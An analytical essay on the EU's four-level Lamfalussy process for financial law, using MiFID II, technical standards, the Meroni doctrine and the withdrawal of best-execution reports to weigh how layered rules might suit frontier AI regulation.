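# The MiFID II levels of legislation as a model for layered AI rules: statute, technical standards and supervisory guidance

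## The four levels and the problem they were built to solve

The European Union makes its financial law in four levels. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, pass a statute (Level 1). The European Commission, the EU's executive, adds binding technical rules (Level 2). Financial supervisors publish guidance that is not legally binding (Level 3). Level 4 is enforcement. This is known as the Lamfalussy process, after Alexandre Lamfalussy, the economist whose committee proposed it in February 2001. It first covered securities (shares, bonds and similar instruments), and the EU later extended it to banking, insurance, pensions and asset management.

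MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, is one statute that works this way. Lawmakers regulating advanced AI face a similar choice about what to fix in statute and what to leave to texts that are easier to change. How much they can borrow from financial regulation depends partly on what problem the levels were meant to solve.

### EU securities law before 2001

Before 2001 the EU had essentially one way to make or change a rule on securities. The Commission, which alone may propose EU laws, drafted a text, and the Council and the Parliament then had to agree on all of it under a procedure called co-decision. Most of the resulting laws were directives, which each member state must write into national law, a step called transposition. A regulation applies throughout the EU without that step, but governments preferred directives because they allowed more national discretion.

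Lamfalussy, Herkströter and colleagues (2001), in *Final Report of the Committee of Wise Men*, reported that co-decision took more than two years on average across all fields of EU law, and longer in financial services. The committee's interim report gave an average of three years for a directive or regulation, even where no political problem arose. Transposition needed at least another 18 months. In *Reflections on the Regulation of European Securities Markets*, a lecture at the Bank of England that May, Lamfalussy (2001) said that getting from the start of drafting to working national law took three to four years in a number of cases. The figures differ somewhat, but by any of them firms did not have to obey a rule until years after work on it began. Some delays were far longer. The Commission had begun work on a takeover directive in 1989 and still had no law twelve years later, and the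 rules on prospectuses and stock-exchange listing had stood for more than twenty years although markets had changed.

The law was also uneven. Ministers often reached agreement by choosing vague words, which about 40 public bodies across the EU then interpreted differently. The member states had no common definition of a public offer of securities, so the same share sale could count as a public offer in one country and a private placement in another. The Investment Services Directive, then the main statute on investment firms, set out how firms must treat clients but left unclear which country's rules governed business between professionals. The Commission brought few cases against member states, partly because the texts were so ambiguous and partly because it had very few staff to do so. In 1997, national regulators had formed a forum, known as FESCO, to agree common standards. It had no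 official status, worked by consensus and could not make binding decisions.

### What the committee diagnosed

EU finance ministers appointed the committee of seven in July 2000 to find out why the process worked so badly and suggest repairs, not to advise on what the EU should regulate. After holding hearings and collecting written replies from investors, firms, regulators and the EU institutions, the committee concluded that the system was too slow, rigid and ambiguous, and failed to separate lasting principles from day-to-day detail.

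Lamfalussy thought the last of these was probably the root of the others. In nearly every national legal system, parliament passes primary law, and the executive or an agency writes secondary law within limits parliament has set. In Belgium, for instance, a royal decree fills in the details of a statute. EU securities law had no working equivalent. The Commission therefore put everything into the directive itself, including technical matter it lacked the expertise to draft. Ministers and members of parliament had to negotiate every line, and they lost sight of the political questions they were competent to settle. When a market changed, even the smallest technical correction had to go through the whole procedure again.

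He based his remedy on the claim that keeping up with markets means adjusting the technical detail, while the core principles can stay the same. If that is right, a lawmaker can put the principles and the detail in separate texts and use a faster procedure to amend the detail.

Lamfalussy's own best example, the takeover directive, shows a limit of the argument. After almost twelve years it got stuck on whether a company's managers may fend off a hostile bid without asking the shareholders. Lamfalussy complained that this question of principle should have surfaced at the start, when it would have been clear what the legislators disagreed about, but he did not say they would have found it easy to agree. The committee also noted that some EU laws outside finance had passed in under eight months when governments wanted them. The levels therefore address delay from negotiating detail but do much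 less about delay from real political disagreement.

### What the committee proposed

At Level 1, the Parliament and the Council would still legislate on a proposal from the Commission, but would confine themselves to what the committee called framework principles. Each statute would also contain a clause, known as an empowerment, specifying which technical measures could follow and how far these could later change without a new statute. The committee gave the example of a law on prospectuses, the documents that companies publish when they offer securities to investors. The statute would define a public offer and set out the powers of the national authorities, while Level 2 measures would list what a prospectus must contain for each type of security. The committee wanted legislators to decide in every statute what belonged at each of these two levels, since the Treaty and the EU's court offered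 only the broad guidance that "essential elements" belong in the basic law.

Level 2 was the new part, and its measures would be binding EU law. The Commission would ask a committee of national securities regulators for technical advice and agree a timetable with it. If the issue was complex, the regulators would first consult the market on the general approach for up to three months. They would then consult on a draft for up to three months. The Commission would turn their advice into a proposal, and a second committee, of senior officials from the member states, would vote on it by qualified majority, a weighted vote, usually within three months. The Parliament would then have one month to check that the measure stayed within the statute. These limits add up to ten months, excluding drafting time, compared with three years for a statute.

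At Level 3 the regulators would act on their own account. They would write common guidelines, agree on interpretations, compare their practices and review one another's work, all by consensus. The results would not be binding, but the committee expected them to carry "considerable authority". It also foresaw that if regulators worked out common standards on a matter that EU law did not cover, the Commission could later turn them into Level 2 law.

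Level 4 was enforcement, chiefly by the Commission, which would check that member states had transposed and applied the law and take them to court if they had not. The committee wanted the Commission to enforce more boldly and to have more staff.

The committee rejected a single European securities regulator for the time being, although it was the more obvious solution. Creating one would have required a new treaty, which would have taken years, and the basic rules for it to apply did not yet exist. The committee left the idea open in case a review in 2004 showed that the levels had failed.

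The Parliament resisted most strongly, because its members feared that Level 2 would erode their right to decide laws jointly with the Council. They asked for a power to call back Level 2 measures. The committee accepted advice that the Treaty did not allow this, and instead offered the Parliament full information and a right to pass a resolution, of which the Commission would have to take the "utmost account". Lamfalussy added that if the Parliament felt cheated, it could refuse to grant powers the next time.

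The heads of state and government endorsed the four levels in Stockholm on 23 March 2001. Their resolution, which Agence Europe (2001) printed in full, also recorded a concession to governments, the Commission's promise to avoid going against "predominant views" in the Council on particularly sensitive measures. Lamfalussy blamed German pressure for this and asked what the phrase could mean, since a majority large enough to block a measure could do so without the promise. IAS Plus' *European goal* (2001) reports that the Commission had set up both committees by July. The regulators' committee was by then called the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), a name it kept for a decade.

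### Two later changes

The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, gave Level 2 a new legal basis and split it into delegated acts and implementing acts. *Regulatory process in financial services*, the European Commission's official guide to the system, explains that a delegated act, under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, supplements or amends non-essential parts of a statute, while an implementing act, under Article 291, sets uniform conditions for applying a statute. Roughly, a delegated act adds to the content of the law, and an implementing act makes sure that everyone applies it in the same way, for example by using the same form. The Treaty also allowed for the veto over delegated acts that the Parliament had wanted in 2001.

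The second change came in 2011, after the financial crisis, when the EU replaced the Level 3 committees with three authorities that had their own staff and stronger powers. CESR became the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The other two are the European Banking Authority and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority. The authorities took over the committees' work on guidance and also began drafting technical standards, which are Level 2 measures that the Commission adopts. A regulatory technical standard (RTS) is adopted as a delegated act, and an implementing technical standard (ITS) as an implementing act. ESMA therefore drafts Level 2 rules, which become binding once the Commission adopts them, and issues non-binding guidance at Level 3.

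| Level | Who acts today | What comes out | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | A statute: a directive or a regulation | Yes, though a directive needs transposition |
| 2 | Commission, for technical standards on a draft from ESMA or a sister authority | Delegated and implementing acts, including technical standards | Yes |
| 3 | ESMA and its sisters, together with national authorities | Guidelines, questions and answers, opinions, briefings | No |
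| 4 | Commission towards member states; national authorities towards firms | Checks, legal action and penalties | It enforces the rules that bind |

### MiFID II as a specimen

MiFID II is Directive 2014/65/EU on markets in financial instruments. It and its companion regulation, MiFIR, have applied since 3 January 2018. They grew out of the Investment Services Directive and then the first MiFID, which the EU adopted in 2004 as one of the early statutes under the new process. They cover firms that trade, advise on investments or manage portfolios for clients, as well as exchanges and other trading venues. They also govern the data that firms and venues must publish or report. National authorities apply most of these rules to firms.

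MiFID II is a useful example partly because of its size. ESMA's *Final report* of 2015 contained 28 draft technical standards. Five dealt with transparency and seven with market microstructure, the mechanics of how trading works. The others covered data, trading venues, commodity derivatives, reporting, post-trading and investor protection. The report ran to over 400 pages, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *MiFID II, MiFIR, MAR and CSDR final draft technical standards published*, and followed three rounds of public consultation papers. At Level 3, ESMA has also answered hundreds of questions on how to interpret the rules.

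MiFID II also shows how far practice has drifted from the 2001 design. In *Tackling the Twin Paradox of EU Financial Regulation*, a policy brief for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Arnal (2025) uses it to illustrate two opposite faults. The first is that legislators wrote too much into Level 1, such as detailed provisions on position limits (caps on how much of a commodity derivative one trader may hold) and tick sizes (the smallest steps by which a price can move). Changing those provisions requires a new statute, which often takes several years, whereas the British regulator can revise its own rulebook. The second is that Level 3 guidance has grown into what Arnal calls "soft obligations", which differ from country to country. The first criticism seems somewhat overstated. ESMA drafted standards on microstructure and commodity derivatives, the fields that include tick sizes and position limits,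 so a good part of that detail did go to Level 2.

Arnal's explanation matters more for anyone copying the system. The EU has 27 sets of national authorities, and governments do not fully trust one another's supervisors, so they write detailed rules to limit what those supervisors can decide. On this account, the excess detail makes up for the lack of a single regulator, which the committee declined to propose. If so, a field with one central supervisor might need less detail.

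The EU institutions have begun to act on both complaints. Statutes of the last legislature alone provided for around 430 Level 2 measures in finance, according to the European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025), and the Commission has announced that it will not adopt the non-essential ones before October 2027. In advice that ESMA (2025) published, a stakeholder group asked lawmakers to follow the Lamfalussy hierarchy strictly and start simplifying at Level 1. On supervision, the Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) announced in October that the Council had agreed its position on a package of reforms, though the Parliament has yet to agree. The package would move oversight of the most significant cross-border trading venues from national authorities to ESMA, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul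 to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026).

### Frontier AI and the appeal of layers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little help. The EU's AI Act does not use the term as a legal category, and its nearest equivalent is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act also has its own layers of rules.

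Layers appeal to lawmakers because the parts of an AI rule go out of date at different rates. A duty to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and to reduce that danger before release, could stand in a statute for decades. The test that measures the danger may be useful only until models score full marks on it, and a safeguard may last only until somebody finds a way around it. A statute that names the test goes out of date with it, while one that names only the goal leaves developers and supervisors to argue about what is enough. Layers would let lawmakers fix the goal and have someone else keep the methods current. Lamfalussy made this argument about securities markets, and the analogy holds only to the extent that the lower levels really do change faster than the statute.

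## What the statute decides and what it may hand down

The Level 1 text of MiFID II sets out the duties of investment firms and trading venues, and covers non-EU firms that operate through a branch. It gives national authorities powers to investigate and requires member states to provide for penalties. Among the duties are clauses that empower the Commission to adopt Level 2 measures, which it could not do without them. Article 89 of MiFID II, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), originally listed more than fifteen clauses that let the Commission adopt delegated acts, and other clauses provide for technical standards. A clause on technical standards may either allow or require ESMA to draft them, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU Legislative Process Explained* (2024). Legislators can also postpone the date a statute applies to give the Commission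 time to adopt the measures firms need in order to comply.

### The essential and the technical

When legislators delegate a power under Article 290, they must define its aims, content, scope and duration, and they must keep the "essential" elements of the law for themselves. The EU's Court of Justice gave some idea of what "essential" means in 2012, when it annulled rules on intercepting migrants at sea. As den Heijer and Tauschinsky (2013) recount in *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law*, the Council had adopted the rules under a delegated power, and the Parliament challenged them for going beyond it. The Court reasoned that letting border guards stop and search ships required legislators to weigh conflicting interests, and could interfere seriously with people's fundamental rights. By that test, even a single sentence may be essential if it settles a political conflict, and a long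 technical annex may not be.

Technical standards face a second limit. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1095/2010* (2010), which created ESMA, provides in Article 10 that regulatory technical standards may not imply "strategic decisions or policy choices" and must stay within the bounds of the statute. Article 15 rules out such choices in implementing technical standards too. This limit does not apply to ordinary delegated acts, which the Commission drafts itself, so they can contain more policy. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power to adopt regulatory technical standards at any time, although standards already in force remain valid.

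Hardly any rule is purely technical. If a standard exempts trades above a certain size from immediate publication, whoever sets that size also decides which trades the public can see right away. Barring technical standards from making policy choices therefore makes most sense if the statute has already set an aim against which experts can judge the number. Suppose an AI statute required developers to keep the risk of a model helping someone to build a weapon "acceptably low". Experts could design the test, but deciding how much risk is acceptable is a policy choice. On the MiFID II model, a technical standard could not make that choice, so legislators would have to settle at least the core of it themselves.

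### How much discretion an agency may have

ESMA has the expertise to write technical standards, yet the Commission adopts them. The usual explanation goes back to a dispute over scrap iron in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU.

Scrap was scarce in the 1950s, and steel companies had to import some at more than the Community price. To stop the higher price from spreading, the Community's executive, the High Authority, set up a scheme that collected contributions from companies using scrap and reimbursed importers for the difference. Two private-law bodies in Brussels ran the scheme and fixed the rate of contribution. Two Italian sister companies named Meroni did not pay, and in October 1956 the High Authority ordered them to.

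The companies complained that nobody had properly explained how the bodies had arrived at the sum. Patrin (2021) studied the court files and reports in *Analysis of the Meroni cases (9/56 and 10/56)* that the High Authority defended itself by pointing to the delegation. It argued that it had not given full reasons because the Brussels bodies had done the work. Because of this defence, a dispute over a bill became a case about who may exercise public power.

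The Court annulled the orders in 1958 because the High Authority had given the two bodies a freer power than its own. If the High Authority had run the scheme itself, it would have had to give reasons and publish its data, but it had not put those duties on the two bodies. The Court also went further than the companies had asked and held that an outside body may receive only "clearly defined executive powers" that a court can review against objective criteria. It reasoned that a wide discretion "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate", and so moves responsibility to someone the Treaty had not given it to.

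The files also show why this mattered to Meroni, a small steelmaker. Meroni complained that an association created by big Italian steel companies was collecting the data for Italy, and Patrin describes the scheme as mostly managed by big companies. Those companies therefore had a hand in setting what their smaller competitors paid. Rules on frontier AI could raise the same worry if legislators left important choices to a body that depended on the leading developers for expertise.

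*Meroni* attracted little notice until the 1990s, when the EU began to create many agencies. Scholars then argued over whether a judgment about private bodies also applied to public ones. The Commission favoured a strict reading, which helped it protect its own powers.

In 2014 the Court applied the doctrine to ESMA. The case concerned short selling, which is the sale of shares that the seller does not own, to profit if the price falls. After the financial crisis, Article 28 of a 2012 regulation gave ESMA the power to restrict or ban the practice in an emergency. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul the article, arguing that it gave ESMA very wide political discretion, contrary to *Meroni*. It also cited *Romano*, a 1981 judgment that lawyers read as forbidding agencies to make general rules, and argued that Articles 290 and 291 allow delegation only to the Commission. Advocate General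 Jääskinen, who advised the Court on the case, recommended annulment on another ground. In his view, the powers went beyond what the EU may do to harmonise its internal market (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament*, 2013).

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected all of these arguments. Its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) rested largely on the conditions written into the law. ESMA may act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that has cross-border implications, and only if national authorities have not acted or have not done enough. It must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, and weigh any harm to the efficiency of markets. It must also review each measure at least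 every three months, so that none becomes permanent through neglect. The Commission can further specify what counts as a threat. Given these provisions, the Court considered ESMA's powers precise enough for judges to review.

*The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (European Law Blog, 2014) explains that the Court did not regard Articles 290 and 291 as a closed system. Other Treaty articles let people challenge the acts of EU agencies in court, which would make no sense if agencies could not adopt any. Commentators disagreed about what was left of *Meroni*. Patrin cites some who thought the Court had stretched the doctrine to fit modern government, and others who thought the Court had reduced it to a few vague conditions.

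An EU agency can therefore take binding decisions if the statute spells out when and how. It is much less certain that an agency could receive a broad power to write rules, and the procedure for technical standards avoids the question by leaving adoption to the Commission. Legislators similarly gave the Commission and the Council control over the plans of the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks in the euro area. These limits matter less for frontier AI at present, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and *Meroni* concerns powers given to outside bodies. They would matter a good deal if the EU created a separate agency for AI.

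### The suitability duty, from statute to guidance

Article 25 of MiFID II sets out the suitability duty. A firm that gives investment advice or manages a client's portfolio must find out about the client's knowledge, experience, finances and objectives, including how much loss the client can bear and how much risk they will accept. It must then recommend only what suits that client. The article leaves open how much information is enough, how a firm should check it, and what happens if the client will not answer.

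Paragraph 8 of the article leaves such questions to the Commission. The text in ESMA's online rulebook lists the subjects a delegated act may cover, including the information to collect and the form of records and reports. The Commission must take into account the kind of service, the kind of product and whether the client is a professional.

The European Commission used this power in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), where Article 54 splits the assessment of suitability into three tests. The investment must meet the client's objectives, the client must be able to bear the financial risk, and the client must have the experience and knowledge to understand it. A firm that cannot get the information it needs may not make a recommendation. A firm that advises through an automated system remains fully responsible for the assessment. A supervisor can check these points one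 by one in a client's file, which would be much harder with the word "suitable" alone.

ESMA's suitability guidelines cover how firms assess their clients. They say firms should not rely too much on what clients think of their own abilities. For example, a firm can ask which products a client has bought, how often and how recently, instead of asking whether the client feels experienced enough to buy a product. A firm may use another method if it still meets Article 54.

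Article 25 requires ESMA to write guidelines on the competence of firms' staff and on which products are hard for clients to understand, but not on suitability. ESMA issued the suitability guidelines under the general power in its founding regulation to issue guidance on any law within its remit. Level 3 guidance can therefore cover subjects that the legislators did not plan for, whereas every Level 2 measure needs its own clause in the statute.

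The division is less tidy than this account suggests. Article 25 also contains a long list of products, down to particular kinds of fund and deposit, that a firm may sell on a client's instructions without checking whether they are appropriate. Critics want this sort of detail out of Level 1. And because MiFID II is a directive, the basic duty applies to firms through 27 national laws, while the detail in the delegated regulation applies directly.

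### When a precise rule is worth writing

The law on delegation limits who may write the detail but gives little guidance on how much to write. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats that as a question of cost. In Kaplow's terms, a rule's content is set before people act, as with a speed limit, while a standard's content is set afterwards, when a judge or official decides whether somebody drove at a reasonable speed. A MiFID II technical standard is a rule in this sense, so "precise rule" and "principle" are clearer terms here.

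A precise rule costs more to write, because somebody has to work out in advance what people should do. A principle costs more to use, because each firm has to work that out for itself, and the supervisor has to do so again when checking the firm. The cost of writing arises once and the cost of use arises every time, so a precise rule pays if people apply it often. How often depends partly on how long the rule lasts. Let *W* be the extra cost of writing the precise rule, *s* the saving each time a firm applies it, *n* the number of firms, *f* the number of times a year each firm applies it, and *T* the years before the rule needs replacing. The precise rule is then cheaper if

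*W* < *n* × *f* × *T* × *s*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the precise rule costs an extra €10 million to write and saves €15,000 per application.

| | Investment firms | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms (*n*) | 5,000 | 10 |
| Applications per firm per year (*f*) | 1 | 6 |
| Life of the rule in years (*T*) | 5 | 2 |
| Total applications | 25,000 | 120 |
| Total saving | €375 million | €1.8 million |
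| Saving per application needed to break even | €400 | about €83,000 |

On these figures, the rule for investment firms repays its cost many times over, while the rule for AI developers loses more than €8 million. Even if the AI rule lasted five years, it would save only €4.5 million.

The bottom row makes the case against a precise AI rule look weaker, however. A saving of €83,000 is small for a company that spends millions on testing a model, and a dispute with a supervisor over whether the tests were adequate could easily cost more. Kaplow also pointed out that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can find out cheaply what that is. One can add this to the inequality as *h*, the harm that a precise rule prevents each time a firm applies it:

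*W* < *n* × *f* × *T* × (*s* + *h*)

One badly tested frontier model could do far more damage than one unsuitable investment, so *h* may outweigh everything else. But *h* can also be negative, because a rule that prescribes an obsolete test takes up effort that developers could have spent on a better one. The longer such a rule stays in force, the more harm it does.

Kaplow's analysis assumes that the regulator knows what compliance costs. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops that assumption. In their model, a regulator that starts with a principle can watch what firms do, infer their costs and then set a better requirement. This works well with many small firms, although some will do too much at first and others will have to make expensive corrections. But a single large bank can exploit this approach. If raising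 more capital later would be very expensive, the bank can hold too little now, knowing that the regulator will not think the correction worth the cost. The regulator can prevent this by announcing a precise rule at the start.

The small number of frontier developers is thus a reason against precise rules in Kaplow's analysis, but a reason for them in that of Kotowski and colleagues. A developer whose model already has millions of users might likewise expect a supervisor to hesitate before ordering the model's withdrawal. But Kotowski and colleagues also found that principles become more attractive when regulators are very unsure about costs, as they surely are with frontier AI.

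Firms also have a simpler reason to prefer principles: they get to interpret them first. A developer that decides whether its own testing was "adequate" also earns money by releasing the model sooner. Kaplow's comparison includes the cost of interpreting a principle but not the bias this incentive can introduce. The bias need not be dishonest, since people tend to find the reading that suits them more reasonable.

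A firm can satisfy the wording of a precise rule and miss its purpose, for instance by training a model to do well on the one test that the rule names. MiFID II guards against this by keeping the general principle in force alongside the detailed rules. A firm that collected every piece of information listed in Article 54 and still recommended an unsuitable investment would breach Article 25.

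## How a binding technical standard is written, changed and withdrawn

Moving detail from a statute into a technical standard helps only if the EU can write the standard in time and change it later. The ESMA Regulation, the 2010 law that created the authority, sets the procedure and most of the time limits. The limits below come from the version of 1 July 2025 on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's online law database.

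### The procedure step by step

Every technical standard starts with an empowering provision in the statute, which names the subject and usually sets a date by which ESMA must deliver a draft. For the regulatory technical standards under MiFID II, that date was 3 July 2015, a year after the statute entered into force.

While drafting, ESMA must hold an open public consultation, analyse the likely costs and benefits, and ask the advice of its Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, a standing panel that includes firms, consumers and academics. It may skip the consultation and the analysis only if they would be "highly disproportionate" to the draft's scope and impact or to the urgency of the matter. Articles 10 and 15 set no minimum or maximum length for the consultation, so only the statutory deadline limits this stage. If ESMA misses that deadline, the Commission may set a new one. If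 ESMA misses the new deadline too, the Commission may write the standard itself, but it must run its own consultation and give ESMA six weeks to propose changes.

Once ESMA submits a draft, the Commission has three months to decide whether to adopt it. Before changing or rejecting the draft, the Commission must send it back with reasons. ESMA then has six weeks to submit a revised version with a formal opinion. If ESMA does not reply, or does not make the changes the Commission asked for, the Commission may adopt its own version or reject the standard. The Commission therefore decides the final content, but the Parliament and the Council receive copies of its exchange with ESMA.

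If the Commission cannot meet the three-month limit, Article 10 requires it only to inform the Parliament and the Council. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission's final decision after ESMA has replied.

The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object to a regulatory technical standard, and either can extend this period by another three. Either can stop the standard by objecting, but neither can amend it. If both say early that they will not object, the standard can enter into force sooner. An older version of Article 13, which Better Regulation reproduces, allowed only one month if the Commission had adopted ESMA's draft unchanged. The EU removed this shorter period in a 2019 reform, which lengthened the procedure for the least disputed standards.

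Implementing technical standards, which cover matters such as forms and procedures, go through a shorter process. The Commission may take a fourth month to decide, but the Parliament and the Council have no comparable period in which to object.

| Step | Who acts | Legal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, consultation, cost-benefit analysis | ESMA | The date in the statute |
| Decision on the draft | Commission | 3 months; 4 at most for an implementing standard |
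| Revision, if the Commission returns the draft | ESMA | 6 weeks |
| Final decision after a return | Commission | None |
| Objection, for regulatory standards only | Parliament or Council | 3 months, extendable to 6 |
| Entry into force | Commission, through the EU's Official Journal | The date stated in the standard |

An undisputed regulatory standard takes about six months after ESMA submits its draft, if each institution uses its full time. A standard that the Commission returns and the Parliament examines at length takes more than ten months. These periods exclude drafting and consultation.

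The same steps apply when the EU amends or repeals a standard. Articles 10 to 15 contain no separate track for small corrections, only the exception for urgent consultations and the option of early consent. A small correction to a technical standard therefore still has to go through all the steps above, though it avoids the full legislative procedure that Lamfalussy complained was needed to change directives.

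### The first round, 2014 to 2018

The Parliament and the Council adopted MiFID II in May 2014 and set January 2017 as the date from which it would apply. The schedule looked sufficient, with a year for ESMA to draft the standards and another eighteen months for the Commission, the objection period and firms' own preparations. The actual timetable was as follows.

| Date | Event | Months since adoption of the statute |
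|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Parliament and Council adopt MiFID II | 0 |
| July 2015 | Deadline for ESMA's drafts | 14 |
| September 2015 | ESMA submits 28 drafts | 16 |
| December 2015 | End of the Commission's three months | 19 |
| May to December 2016 | Commission adopts most of the standards | 24 to 31 |
| January 2017 | Original date of application | 32 |
| March 2017 | Most of the Level 2 texts appear in the Official Journal | 34 |
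| January 2018 | MiFID II applies | 44 |

If legislators had kept the original date, firms would have had to obey the statute almost three months before most of the standards were law.

ESMA consulted three times on its package of draft standards and delivered it less than three months late. The Commission then caused a longer delay by taking between eight and fourteen months to make a decision due in three. In the spring of 2016 it sent back three of the drafts, which covered transparency in bond and derivatives trading, position limits, and the test for when a company that trades commodities alongside its main business needs a licence as an investment firm. It did not adopt the standards on position limits and the licence test until December. The EU published almost the whole package together at the end of the following March, including standards that the Commission had adopted the previous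 June.

The official reason for postponing the statute was the computer systems it required. Its rules on transparency and reporting depend on a common database of everything that trades in the EU. When the Commission proposed the delay in February 2016, it said ESMA would have to collect data from about 300 trading venues on about 15 million financial instruments. Delays to the standards also delayed this work, because ESMA could not finish specifying the database until the standards were settled, and firms and national authorities could not connect to it until ESMA had specified it.

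MiFID II's application date was set in the statute, so moving it took another statute. The Parliament and the Council passed it in June 2016, less than five months after the proposal, while the Commission was still working through the technical standards. Legislation was faster than standard-setting here, although it is usually expected to be slower, because the question was simple and nearly everyone wanted the same answer.

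The Commission had proposed MiFID II in October 2011, so more than six years passed before firms had to comply. Lamfalussy thought that even three to four years was too long. His examples were smaller laws, so the comparison is rough, but MiFID II is no evidence that the levels produce a first set of rules faster. If the levels save time, it should be when the rules are later changed.

### The second round, from 2024

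The EU revised MiFIR and parts of MiFID II in 2024, in what is usually called the MiFIR review. The cha‌nges affected what venues and firms must publish about trades in bonds and derivatives. They also prepared for consolidated tapes, which are single feeds of prices and trades from venues across the EU.

The revised statute took effect on 28 March 2024, before many of its technical standards were ready, according to a position paper by ISDA (2026), the trade association for derivatives markets. The first large group appeared in the Official Journal about nineteen months later, in November 2025. In December, ESMA was still sending the Commission draft standards on the transparency of derivatives trades and on a consolidated tape for derivatives traded outside exchanges, according to Agence Europe's *MiFIR III* (2025). If the institutions took all the time they were allowed, those standards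 could not enter into force before mid-2026, more than two years after the statute.

This was faster than the first round, but not by much given that it revised existing rules. It caused less trouble mainly because the EU had prepared for the gap. The statute contained transitional provisions, the Commission published a notice explaining how to read them, and ESMA confirmed that the old standards would stay in use until new ones applied. ISDA describes this as a coordinated approach that let the statute start on time without a sudden break.

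That solution works only if there is an old standard to keep. A 2024 revision of EMIR, the EU's main law on derivatives, required some firms to hold an active account at an EU clearing house and to clear some of their interest-rate derivatives there. (A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and pays if one of them defaults.) The duty applied from June 2025, but the technical standard explaining how to meet it came out only on 6 February 2026. For almost eight months, firms had to comply with the statute alone, and then they had to adapt to the standard. ISDA represents the affected firms and has an interest in presenting the burden as large, but the Commission had acknowledged the same problem of mismatched dates as early as 2007.

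ISDA wants the ESMA Regulation to say that a statutory duty doesn't apply until a suitable date after its technical standards are final. Some laws already work this way. The regulation on the pan-European personal pension product applied twelve months after the publication of certain delegated acts, and the security rules in the second Payment Services Directive applied eighteen months after the relevant technical standard entered into force. In December 2025 the Council also called for statutes and their Level 2 acts to apply at the same time "as a rule".

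The drawback is that an agency that is slow to write the standard could hold up a duty that elected legislators had already agreed. ISDA also acknowledges doubts about whether a general rule of this kind would be lawful. One compromise is a long-stop date, on which the duty applies whether or not the standard is ready. ISDA rejects it because firms could still face a duty with no standard or only a draft to guide them.

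For frontier AI, the long-stop date seems better than ISDA allows. Delaying a duty to use a particular clearing house by a few months may do little harm. But a duty to prevent a model from helping people build weapons would be a bad one to postpone indefinitely, and a developer could start to meet it without waiting for a standard. The uncertainty would be a real drawback, but legislators could reduce it by having the AI Office accept any reasonable method until the standard arrived.

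### How the EU withdrew the best-execution reports

Article 27 of MiFID II requires firms to get the best possible result for clients when carrying out their orders, taking account of price, cost, speed and the likelihood that the trade will go through. Legislators required two kinds of public report so that investors could check whether firms met this duty, known as best execution. ESMA drafted a technical standard for each kind of report.

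RTS 27 required trading venues and certain dealers to publish detailed data every three months on each financial instrument they traded, free of charge and in machine-readable form. The data included prices around set times of the day, costs, and how quickly orders were executed. RTS 28 required each investment firm to name, once a year, the five venues to which it had sent the most business in each class of instrument, and to summarise the quality of execution it had obtained.

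The reports were meant to let investors compare venues and firms, so that competition would reduce the need for supervision. That was a reasonable aim, but when the Commission reviewed the RTS 27 reports, it found that hardly anyone read them. Very few people downloaded them from the venues' websites, and they contained too many figures to allow a meaningful comparison. Download counts are crude evidence of readership, since one data company could download a file and use it to serve many clients. But there was little sign of this happening on any scale, and large investors could already buy analyses of their trading costs from specialists.

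Removing the reports took much longer than discovering that they were not useful:

- In July 2020 the Commission proposed suspending the RTS 27 reports as part of its response to the pandemic.
- In February 2021 the Parliament and the Council suspended them until the end of February 2023. Because they did so in a directive, member states first had to transpose the suspension, and ESMA asked national authorities not to prioritise enforcement in the meantime.
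- In November 2021 the Commission proposed abolishing the RTS 27 duty permanently.
- In February 2023 the suspension ran out, with the permanent change still under negotiation. ESMA had already asked the authorities for restraint a second time.
- In March 2024 the MiFIR review abolished the duties behind both RTS 27 and RTS 28. Member states had until September 2025 to transpose the change.

Venues started publishing RTS 27 reports in 2018 and could in practice stop in 2021, after less than three years of regular use. The EU took about five years to complete the report's legal removal.

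The United Kingdom inherited the same rules when it left the EU. Its Financial Conduct Authority consulted on abolishing both reports in April 2021 and abolished them that December. The EU's first suspension took about as long, seven months from proposal to adoption, so the UK was faster only in making the change permanent.

The obstacle was the duty to publish data, which was in Article 27 itself. The Commission could have used the Level 2 procedure to shorten the tables, or even to repeal RTS 27, but repeal would have left venues with a duty to report and no agreed format. A Level 2 measure is only as easy to withdraw as the Level 1 duty it serves. If a statute on frontier AI ordered developers to publish a certain report every quarter, putting the template in a technical standard would not make the report any easier to abolish. It would be easier to abolish if the statute instead gave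 the Commission the power to require such reports and to stop requiring them.

### The standards that the Commission put off

By 2025 the number of empowerments had itself become a problem. In a letter dated 1 October 2025, the Commission told the three supervisory authorities and the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority which of the roughly 430 empowerments from 2019 to 2024 it would put off until at least October 2027. EIOPA published the letter and its list five days later in *European Commission's letter to the ESAs and AMLA* (2025). The list covers 115 empowerments, more than a quarter of the total, according to CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2*.

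The European Commission's reasons were that large numbers of Level 2 acts raise compliance costs, make the law more complex, and take the Parliament and the Council a great deal of time to scrutinise. As a rough estimate, if half of the 430 measures were open to objection and the Commission adopted them evenly over five years, the Parliament would have about eleven before it at any moment, even if it never extended the objection period. Few members could read that many technical texts closely, so a right to object to so many measures gives less control than it appears to.

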